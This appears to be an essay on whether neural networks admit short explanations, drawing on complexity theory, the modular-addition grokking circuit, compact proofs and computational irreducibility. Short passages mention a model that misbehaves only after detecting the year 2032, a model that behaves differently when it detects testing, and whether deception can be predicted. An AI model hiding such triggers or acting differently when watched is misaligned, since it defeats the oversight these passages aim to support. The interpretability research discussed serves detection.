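The size of the weight file is a poor guide to its complexity, because training does not pick a file at random. Anyone with the training program, the data and the random seed can reproduce the weights (if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly), so the file's complexity is at most about their combined length. Some of the file is also arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons in a layer of 512, along with their weights, leaves every output unchanged, and their order alone accounts for $\log_2(512!)$, or about 3,900 bits. But neither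 point brings a language model's complexity anywhere near a kilobyte, because the training text is enormous and contains many unrelated facts, like Lillicrap and Kording's clowns and balloons. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no paragraph captures everything such a model does.

A paragraph is a reasonable limit for what a person can hold in mind at one time, but people can learn more than that. Medical students, for example, learn the body one organ at a time, and no doctor mentally simulates all of it at once.

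A short explanation implies that a smaller model is possible only if the explanation contains everything the model needs to do its job. An explanation of how a model looks up facts can leave out the facts themselves, just as a librarian can explain how a catalogue works without listing the books. A short explanation also doesn't imply a faster model, since a short program can take far longer to run than a long one that stores its answers.

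Researchers can also shorten an explanation by narrowing its scope. The induction heads described earlier explain in a few sentences why a language model repeats an invented name, even though the model is huge. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, thinks the whole debate about length and precision is premature. He says he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs the basic idea of how such a thing could work at all, not a description of every plate and cable, and that idea might well fit in a paragraph.

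In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics who think explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to expect that researchers can find a short explanation if one exists. It doesn't show that one exists, because a printed table of random digits is also closed, deterministic and man-made, and it has no short explanation.

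### Trading length for error

The premise about edge cases is harder to assess. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication, quantifies the trade-off between a description's length and its error as the minimum number of bits needed to keep the error within a given limit. Rao defines $\kappa_f(\delta)$ as the length of the shortest explanation of a model $f$ with error at most $\delta$. This length never increases as the permitted error grows.

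How fast it falls depends on the model. Suppose that someone wants to describe a million yes/no answers that are as random as coin tosses. If the description may get a fraction $D$ of them wrong, then it needs

$$R(D) = 1 - H(D), \qquad H(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

bits per answer. An exact description takes a million bits. Allowing 11% errors halves this to 500,000. A one-kilobyte description gets about 45% of the answers wrong, which is barely better than guessing.

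Now suppose that 99% of the answers are "yes" and the rest are scattered at random. An exact description takes about 81,000 bits. "Always yes" takes very few bits and is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong about all 10,000 exceptions. Anyone who judges explanations by average error will prefer "always yes", and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that this is dangerous if the exceptions are the cases that matter.

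However, rare cases don't always need a long description. If the 10,000 exceptions all have the same cause, one more sentence covers them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who sample ordinary inputs would never see it misbehave, but the rule fits on one line. Hilton thinks that for such failures, examining the inside of the network is more promising than sampling its outputs. So the argument from edge cases is strong when the exceptions are unrelated, but much weaker when a few mechanisms produce them.

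The number of inputs also matters. Rao considers a function of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output cannot change faster than some rate $L$. One way to describe it to within an error $\delta$ is to divide the inputs into small cells and record one output per cell. The number of cells needed grows like $(L/\delta)^d$. If each input needs ten divisions, two inputs require 100 recorded values and ten inputs require 10 billion. The worst functions of this kind need that many, but a constant function also meets the condition and can be described by one value, however many inputs it has.

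Real data usually fill only a small part of the possible inputs. If a model takes 1,000 numbers but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10, but 10 billion values still won't fit in anyone's head. Within $\delta/L$ of a single input, one value is enough. Rao claims that explanations stay short in wider regions too, but his proof relies on a short program that returns values it has never stored. The function needs some further regularity to have a short explanation over a useful range of inputs.

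### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem may look like a proof of the argument from size. According to the theorem, if an explanation $g$ is simpler than a model $f$ by more than a certain constant $c$, so that $K(g) < K(f) - c$, then $g$ and $f$ differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. Then $K(f)$ could not be greater than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

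The theorem is true but uninformative, because it follows directly from the definition of complexity. It guarantees only that the explanation fails on at least one input. It also compares the explanation's length with $K(f)$, which nobody can compute and which may be far smaller than the weight file. Finally, it assumes that an explanation is a program that imitates the model on every input, and that shorter programs are easier to understand. But a circuit that explains one behaviour is not meant to cover other inputs, and some very short programs are unreadable.

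Rao then argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. His argument requires the error to grow as the gap in complexity grows. But the bound he cites is the smallest amount by which a wrong output can differ from the right one, which doesn't depend on the gap. It also bounds only the worst-case error, so an explanation that fails on one input in a trillion can still have an average error close to zero.

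Rao also has a result that looks stronger, about random yes/no functions. His proof shows that any description up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. He claims this for any description noticeably shorter than the table, but someone who stores three quarters of the table and guesses the rest will be wrong only about an eighth of the time. The result also applies to functions without any pattern, and a network that learned such a function could not do well on inputs it had never seen.

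### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of human-readable rules can describe a large language model's behaviour on all inputs. Cheng reasons that such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from specialists. But expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities must lie in what the rules leave out.

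Cheng's argument uses "expert system" to mean both the rules people wrote down by interviewing specialists and any possible set of rules. History shows that the rules from interviews were too weak, but not that every possible set is. A language model's computation is a very long list of instructions to multiply and add, each of which a person can read. A computer from the 1980s could have carried them out, given enough memory and time. If "human-readable" is supposed to exclude this list, it must mean something like "short enough for a person to read", and then Cheng's argument depends on the argument from size.

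The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Even if no readable set of rules covers everything a model can do, some of its valuable abilities may still have good explanations. For example, copying a name correctly from earlier in a document is useful, and people understand fairly well how models do it. Cheng says interpretability research should build local causal understanding instead of seeking a complete explanation, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

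The failure of expert systems is some evidence against short explanations of skills such as diagnosis and conversation. Specialists spent years trying to write rules for these skills, and the rules left out most of what the specialists knew. If short, complete descriptions exist, people can't find them by asking experts what they do.

### A network that adds by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-known short explanation of a whole network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network saw 30% of them in training. Judging by its dimensions, the network has about 227,000 weights, which take up nearly a megabyte at 32 bits each.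 A table of all the answers would take about 11 kilobytes.

The network replaces the table with rotations:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, $a$ becomes the angle $\alpha = 2\pi k a/113$ and $b$ becomes $\beta = 2\pi k b/113$. The embedding, which gives each token its starting list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
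2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these to add the angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights turn the result back by the angle $\gamma = 2\pi k c/113$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

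4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. With $a = 100$, $b = 50$ and $c = 37$, the difference $a+b-c$ is 113, so the angle is exactly $k$ full turns and the score is 1 at every frequency. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from 45, which scores 0.998 at $k = 14$. The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and 45 scores only 1.4.

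This pattern appeared throughout the network. The embedding, broken down into waves, had noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and the later layers used five of them. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, with a remainder of under 0.55% of its size. The neuron activity along each pattern matched $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ or $\sin(\alpha+\beta)$, which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a simple formula in one frequency.

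Interventions showed that the network also uses these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five made the error 70% smaller, so the part the explanation leaves out was slightly harmful. When the researchers kept only the neural activity outside the ten patterns, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

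The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that did not show in the network's answers. The network memorised its training examples early on, but it began to get new sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly improved. Researchers call this delay grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found that the rotation mechanism had been growing gradually for thousands of passes before the jump, which came while the network was clearing away what it had memorised. However, they could not predict when the jump would happen.

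A reader who knows the method needs only 22 bits to specify which five of the 56 distinct frequencies a network uses. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the feed-forward layer computes, not how its neurons compute it. A later attempt on a similar network listed the layer's behaviour on every input, which compresses nothing. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still trying to explain how two-layer networks turn waves of these frequencies into exact addition, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can lead to different circuits.

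The explanation is short largely because the task is regular. A network trained on 30% of the sums can get the others right only because one rule covers them all. No such rule exists for naming capital cities, so a model that names them may have to store each one separately.

### Using proofs to measure understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure how much work an explanation saves. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

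The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ (nearly 17 million) inputs. To do better, the researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number. Each model puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next smaller one, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The model then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

Because of how attention mixes its inputs, a model that is right on certain simpler lists, each with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more varied lists built from them, so the proof has to check only the simpler lists. More drastic shortcuts treat the attention pattern as a single trend, in which larger numbers get more attention, and put an upper limit on how much harm the rest of the pattern could do.

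| Proof | Operations to check it | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% | About 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler lists | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour, given what the proof already assumes about its structure. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers to measure, so they relied on more understanding. Some of this connection is built in, since the researchers shortened the proofs using what they understood. There is more independent evidence from comparing models using equally long proofs that treated attention as a single trend. The guarantee was better for models in which that trend did dominate, and in the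 clearest case this accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test for any causal-mechanistic explanation, because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

The main obstacle was noise. In these models, the trend in attention is about 600 times as strong as the next largest pattern, so ignoring everything else causes little error. But attention comes from several matrices multiplied together. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Similarly, ten thousand random errors of plus or minus 0.01 usually add up to about 1 because most cancel, but if we can't assume any cancelling, we have to allow for a total of 100.

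Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, a mechanism might be easy to describe even though it takes a very long argument to guarantee that nothing interferes with it. Their models have one layer and no feed-forward neurons, so it is hard to say how serious the problem would be in a language model, but errors have more chances to build up when there are more layers.

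### A short program can lack a short explanation

One response is to settle for less than a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes judging an explanation by the surprise that remains after it is given, plus the information needed to state it. A lower total is better. One example is a small logic circuit that returns TRUE on all 256 of its inputs. Someone who expected each output to be a coin toss would face 256 bits of surprise. The best explanation in the example brings the total down to 23 bits.

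The shortest program with the same outputs as this circuit ignores its input and returns TRUE. It predicts the circuit perfectly but doesn't explain why those particular gates never return FALSE. Similarly, "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" is a much shorter program than the rotation method and gives every correct answer, but it doesn't explain why removing frequency 14 damages the network while removing frequency 15 does no harm. A few kilobytes of training code and the random seed would reproduce every weight, but the reader still wouldn't know how the network adds.

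The length of a program and the length of an explanation have to be measured separately. The models that pick the largest of four numbers have only about 8,300 weights each, which is short for a program, but checking what those weights do on every input takes about 140 trillion operations. The explanation shortens that check. For a language model, the corresponding baseline is a record of every step it takes on every input within the chosen scope. That record is far longer than the weight file, so an explanation can save its reader a great deal of work even if it is no shorter than the model.

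## Can behaviour be predicted without running the system?

An explanation saves its reader work only if it lets them find an answer in fewer steps than the system itself takes. For example, the heat balance of a house gives the burner's running time for a day without tracing the system through that day. For some systems, mathematicians have proved that certain shortcuts do not exist. Each proof rules out only a particular form of answer for a particular class of problems, and many explanations are still possible despite all of these proofs.

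### The quintic equation

Schoolchildren learn a formula for the solutions of $ax^2+bx+c=0$. Italian mathematicians of the 16th century found longer formulas for equations whose highest power is $x^3$ or $x^4$. All of these formulas combine the coefficients using only arithmetic and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on). In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula solves every quintic, an equation whose highest power is $x^5$.

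Quintics still have solutions, and some of them have solutions in radicals. For example, $x^5=2$ has the solution $\sqrt[5]{2}$. The equation $x^5-x-1=0$ has none in radicals, but anyone can find its one real solution with Newton's method, which replaces a guess $x$ by

$$x - \frac{x^5-x-1}{5x^4-1}$$

Three rounds starting from 1.2 give 1.167304, which is correct to six decimal places. Abel's theorem also doesn't rule out formulas that use other kinds of functions. In 1858 Charles Hermite solved the general quintic using a more exotic family of functions.

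Around 1830 Évariste Galois explained why some equations cannot be solved in radicals. He considered the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that keep every algebraic relation among them true. Taking a root can account only for rearrangements that go round in a cycle, so a formula in radicals exists only if the whole set of rearrangements can be broken down into cyclic layers. This is always possible with up to four solutions. Five solutions have 120 rearrangements, and 60 of these form a set that cannot be broken down this way. The equation $x^5-x-1=0$ allows all 120, so it has no such formula, while $x^5=2$ allows only 20, which can be broken down. Someone who understands this can work out whether a new equation has a formula before looking for one.

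### A solution that nobody can use

Under Newton's laws, two bodies orbiting each other each follow an ellipse, but no comparably simple description covers three bodies. Physicists had solved the two-body problem using conserved quantities, such as energy, which stay constant throughout the motion. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that the three-body problem has no further conserved quantities of a certain smooth kind, so the usual method could not produce a general formula.

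Karl Sundman published a solution to the three-body problem in 1912. His infinite series gives the positions of the bodies at any time, for every starting arrangement with some overall rotation, but it converges extremely slowly. In 1930 David Beloriszky estimated that matching the accuracy of astronomical observations would take at least $10^{8{,}000{,}000}$ terms. The terms also don't show what the orbits look like. So a formula can be exact without being a shortcut or a mental model. The physicist Stephen Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that people can always build some formula for the outcome of a process, but that it counts as a shortcut only if it is simple and easy to evaluate.

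Astronomers compute orbits in small time steps, which amounts to running the system. They also have good explanations of special cases. In 1772 Joseph-Louis Lagrange showed that three bodies at the corners of an equilateral triangle can orbit while keeping that shape. If one body is much heavier than the others, as the Sun is, a small body near the third corner tends to stay there. So we should expect asteroids to share Jupiter's orbit, some a sixth of the way round ahead of the planet and others a sixth behind. Astronomers found the first one in 1906.

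### Weather and climate

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127, and after a couple of simulated months the two runs had nothing in common. In a chaotic system like this one, a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state grows roughly exponentially:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad t_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

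Here $\lambda$ is the growth rate, $\Delta$ is the largest error the forecaster can accept and $t_{\max}$ is how long the forecast stays useful. If errors double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by about 6.6 days, and a further tenfold improvement adds only the same again. In the real atmosphere, each improvement gains less time, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this sets a limit that better measurements cannot remove. Meteorologists usually put it at around two weeks.

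The limit applies to the weather on a particular day, as forecast from imperfect measurements. It does not apply to averages. Nobody can forecast Chicago's temperature for a given day next January, but the month will be colder than July. A simple calculation even gives a rough temperature for the whole Earth, by setting the sunlight it absorbs equal to the heat it radiates:

$$\frac{S(1-a)}{4} = \sigma T^4$$

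With sunlight $S$ of 1,361 watts per square metre, a reflected share $a$ of 0.3 and the physical constant $\sigma = 5.67\times10^{-8}$, the temperature $T$ comes to 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The actual average is about 15 °C, mostly because greenhouse gases trap heat. A student can use this model to predict in their head that the Earth will warm if ice melts and $a$ falls. *Prediction* (2010) describes the same contrast for the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions but the gas law still gives the pressure.

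Chaos limits prediction when people can't measure the starting state exactly. A researcher knows a network's weights and input to the last bit, so chaos by itself does not prevent prediction, though a small change to the input may still change the output greatly.

### Theorems about all programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, $H$. Then we could write a program $D$ that takes a program's code and uses $H$ to check whether that program stops when given its own code. If $H$ outputs yes, $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs no, $D$ stops. When $D$ is given its own code, it stops exactly when $H$ outputs that it doesn't, so $H$ is wrong in at least one case.

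In 1953, Henry Rice extended Alan Turing's result on the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs compute. For example, no method can decide for all programs whether a program ever outputs zero. The only exceptions are questions that have the same answer for every program.

Both theorems apply only to methods that must work on every program. It is easy to prove that a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops, and engineers routinely prove things about particular programs. The theorems also don't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know". Some individual programs are still hard to analyse. One takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether it stops for every starting number, but Turing's theorem doesn't rule out finding the answer.

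The theorems do not cover a network with a fixed maximum input length, because in principle someone could test every input. With 50,000 possible tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ inputs. Testing them all would take far too much computation, but a good explanation might reduce the amount needed to predict the network's behaviour.

### Irreducible systems

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Unlike chaos, irreducibility would hinder prediction even for someone who knew the starting state exactly.

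Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and at every step each cell takes a colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns and a rule assigns a colour to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules, numbered 0 to 255. Some are easy to predict, such as Rule 90, which makes a cell black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern after 1,024 steps has only two black cells, 1,024 places to the left and right of the starting cell. A short calculation gives this result without running the intermediate steps.

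Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If $l$, $c$ and $r$ are the left, centre and right cells (1 for black, 0 for white), the new colour is

$$c' = l \;\text{XOR}\; (c \;\text{OR}\; r)$$

Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. A single black cell grows into a triangle with some regularity on the left and apparent noise elsewhere. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in the centre column are black and that the column does not become repetitive within them. Finding the $n$th cell by running the rule takes on the order of $n^2$ cell updates. One of the prizes was for settling whether every method needs at least about $n$ steps. Wolfram had wondered about this for more than 35 years and nobody had proved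 it, so Rule 30, the best-known example of irreducibility, was still only conjectured to be irreducible.

People can explain some things about Rule 30, such as why no two columns can both become periodic. Erica Jen proved this in 1986. The rule can be solved for the left cell, $l = c' \;\text{XOR}\; (c \;\text{OR}\; r)$, so two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. If both became periodic, everything to their left would have to repeat as well, but the starting row rules this out. A similar argument covers columns that are farther apart.

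Random-looking behaviour is weak evidence of irreducibility. Wolfram describes a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for 200 steps, but settles on one colour after 251 and keeps it for at least a million more. He still holds that practically all behaviour that is not obviously repetitive or nested is irreducible. He derives this from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven hypothesis that, roughly, nearly all processes that produce such behaviour are equally powerful as computers.

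The evidence is firmer for Rule 110, in which a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black unless both of its neighbours are black. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. So no method can decide, for every starting row, how it will behave in the long run. As with Turing's theorem, particular cases can be easy. An all-white row, for example, stays white forever.

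### Asking for less detail

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram blames irreducibility for science's slow progress with complex systems. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), objected that scientists rarely want every detail. They looked for coarse-grainings, simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the original. Their method has three steps:

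1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and work out how each block changes over $N$ steps, which depends only on that block and its two neighbours.
2. Sort the possible blocks into a smaller number of types. This is where detail is lost.
3. Check that the types of three neighbouring blocks always determine the type of the middle block $N$ steps later. If they don't, sort the blocks differently or change $N$.

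If the check succeeds, the types form an automaton of their own. With $f$ for the original rule, $g$ for the coarse one and $P$ for the sorting, every starting row $a$ satisfies

$$P\big(f^{Nt}(a)\big) = g^{\,t}\big(P(a)\big)$$

for every number of coarse steps $t$. Anyone who wants only the types can sort the starting row and run the coarse rule. The match is exact, with no error that builds up over time.

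Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, shows how much coarse-graining can help. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The resulting coarse automaton is Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Each solid black region therefore loses one block from each end at every coarse step. A region 30 blocks wide disappears after 15 coarse steps, or 45 steps of Rule 146, which a person can work out in their head. The smaller patterns continue, but the coarse rule gives no information about them.

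Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. They did not know whether these 16 lack a coarse-graining or whether their computers were too slow to find one. The number of possibilities to search grows quickly with block size, from 65,534 ways to sort blocks of four cells into two types to over four billion for blocks of five.

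The figure of 240 does not mean that 240 rules became easy to predict. The longer 2006 paper by Israeli and Goldenfeld, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describes coarse rules that vary greatly in usefulness:

| Original automaton | Cells per block | What the coarse version tracks | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 3 | The shrinking of solid black regions | All smaller patterns |
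| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | Empty road, flowing traffic and jams | The exact position of each car |
| Rule 110 | 6 | 63 types of block out of an original 64 | Almost nothing, so prediction is hardly easier |
| Rule 110 | 5 | Whether a block is white-black-white-black-white | Everything else |
| Albert and Culik's universal automaton | 2 | Three kinds of lasting structure | The more complicated details |

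The five-cell version of Rule 110 is perfectly predictable because Rule 110 never produces that sequence. The sequence can occur only in the starting row, so the answer is "no" from then on. This is the only case among the 256 rules in which Israeli and Goldenfeld could prove that an irreducible system had a predictable coarse version, and they call it trivial. *Prediction* overstates the result when it reports that Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from the right perspective. Albert and Culik's 14-colour automaton, which can also carry out any computation, is a more interesting case, but its coarse version depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in its rule.

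They also constructed an example that shows the logic more clearly. Each cell has a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but we can ignore the letters and predict the digits easily. So knowing that a system is irreducible isn't enough to tell whether a particular question about it has a quick answer.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, because the update rule for large blocks has a huge table but a very short description: a small program can generate the table from the original rule. They tested the link between short descriptions and coarse-graining on thousands of random rules and found support for it, but they did not prove it. Many of the coarse-grainings they expect at large scales are of the trivial kind, based on a sequence that never reappears. In the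 2004 paper, they limited their optimism to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. A trained network has billions of different weights, so while their results show that an irreducible system can have predictable aspects, they don't show that networks do.

### The argument against interpretability

Cheng attributes to Wolfram the view that if people insisted on understandable machine learning, they would cut it off from the power of irreducible processes. Park, in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), develops irreducibility into a case against relying on mechanistic interpretability for safety. His concern is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The argument has five steps:

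1. Large networks resemble brains and ecosystems more than they resemble planets or hand-written software.
2. Ecosystems are computationally irreducible. Park takes this from the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who give three reasons: nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, ecological communities are complex, and entirely new situations can arise.
3. The same reasons will probably apply to advanced AI agents and the environments they act in.
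4. The most efficient way to predict an irreducible agent is to run it in its exact environment, and data about its internals offer no shortcut.
5. So the study of circuits is unlikely to yield reliable predictions about new situations in the time available. Coarse models may do so, but only for a limited range of questions.

Park's example of a successful coarse model is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most species produce about as many sons as daughters. If sons were scarce, each son would have more offspring on average than each daughter, so parents who tended to have sons would gain more grandchildren. The model predicts a precise ratio, but Park thinks such precision is extremely rare in biology.

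The second step relies on a plausible but unproven judgement about ecosystems. Irreducibility is hard to prove even for a one-line rule like Rule 30. Beckage and colleagues say they can't predict which tree will fill a gap in a forest, but they can roughly predict the forest's overall mix of species. They add that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. Such explanations may be true without giving anyone a mental model that would have predicted the behaviour.

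The fourth step is right about predictions in full detail, but most of the replies to Park's post concern coarser ones. A commenter named Erik pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. He suggested that inspecting a model closely could allow similarly coarse predictions. For example, researchers might find a computation that checks whether the model is being tested, and see that the model behaves very differently when they change the result. Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument would imply that people are unpredictable too, although we predict one another quite well from goals, habits and knowledge.

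Park agreed with Beth and said his main point was that intentions are hard to read from internal data, and that such readings might not hold in a new environment. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns whether a finding will generalise, not irreducibility. Another commenter noticed that Park sometimes asked for predictions that were likely to hold and sometimes for guaranteed ones. Hardly any science outside fundamental physics offers guarantees, yet chemistry predicts new cases well and ecology predicts them badly. The commenter thought that irreducibility turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property.

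A question is coarse, in Israeli and Goldenfeld's sense, if the details left out never affect the answer. "Does this program stop?" and "Is the millionth cell in the centre column black?" need only a yes or no, but they aren't necessarily coarse, because the answer can depend on small details. "Will this model deceive its users?" may or may not be coarse. If one mechanism produces deception in many situations, a researcher who finds it can predict many of those cases. If deception depends on the exact wording of each conversation, there may be no method that takes less computation than running the model.

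Park's main historical evidence is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain that he thinks failed because of irreducibility. But irreducibility only means that people can't predict a system faster than by running it, which doesn't prevent them from building a working copy. The project lacked much of the information needed to build one, whereas a researcher who studies a neural network already has the network. Beren, a commenter with experience in neuroscience, listed further advantages: researchers can read every weight and activation, know the training data and repeat experiments on identical copies. Park had already argued in his post that easier access to a network's internals doesn't remove irreducibility. He is right, but that access does make looking for the predictable parts much easier.

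### One pass, long outputs and agents

How much irreducibility matters depends on what the network is doing. A single pass through a language model produces probabilities for the next token. It takes a fixed amount of computation, roughly two operations per weight for each token of input. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, which modern hardware performs in a fraction of a second. The pass always ends, so the halting problem does not arise. Anyone who wants the output for one input can run the model. Explanations are useful for predicting the outputs for a class of inputs too large for anyone to run.

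In a long output, each token becomes part of the input for the next. A 10,000-token answer therefore takes 10,000 passes in sequence, and one different word near the beginning may change everything after it. In 2021 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that an idealised transformer, with unlimited precision and no limit on its number of steps, can carry out any computation. Questions about its eventual output can therefore be undecidable. Real models have limited memory, so their behaviour is decidable in principle, but the number of possible texts is too large for this to help much.

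An agent's behaviour also depends on things outside the network. If a model books travel over several hundred steps, its next action depends on websites, prices and other people's replies, and no researcher has an exact copy of these. Park's argument is strongest here, and one commenter defended it by arguing that dangerous outcomes may arise through feedback from the world that nobody could identify from the model's internals.

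Some predictions about agents remain easy because they follow from constraints. Three bodies moving under their own gravity can't gain total energy, however complicated their orbits become. Likewise, an agent without access to any means of payment can't buy a ticket, whatever happens inside its network, as long as the access controls hold. Park recommends simple safety plans of this kind, which limit what an agent can do. These plans require little knowledge of the network, but they don't help predict which of the permitted actions the agent will take.

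## Can the system be understood part by part?

A person can understand a large system only by studying a few parts at a time and treating the rest as background, as a heating engineer does with a furnace and its thermostat. This fails when every part depends heavily on what all the others are doing.

### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who ran the chess experiment with Chase, explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why so many systems come apart into pieces. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so a call costs him only the unit in his hands. If there is a 1% chance of a call with each part, getting through $n$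 parts in a row takes on average

$$\frac{0.99^{-n}-1}{0.01}$$

steps. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 111 units at 10.6 steps each, or fewer than 1,200 steps, which makes him about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) Simon thought that evolution would likewise produce complex things much sooner from stable intermediate units.

He called systems whose parts interact mostly within themselves nearly decomposable. His example was a building in which heat passes quickly between cubicles in the same room and slowly between rooms. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. If cubicles in a room exchange heat at a rate $k$ of 1 per hour, and the wall between the rooms passes it at a rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 per hour, then approximately

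$$\text{gap within a room} \propto e^{-2kt}, \qquad \text{gap between rooms} \propto e^{-\varepsilon t}$$

A difference between cubicles halves every 21 minutes, while a difference between rooms takes nearly three days to halve. Someone predicting the next few minutes in one room can therefore ignore the other room, and a forecast for the next week needs only the two room averages rather than all four cubicle values.

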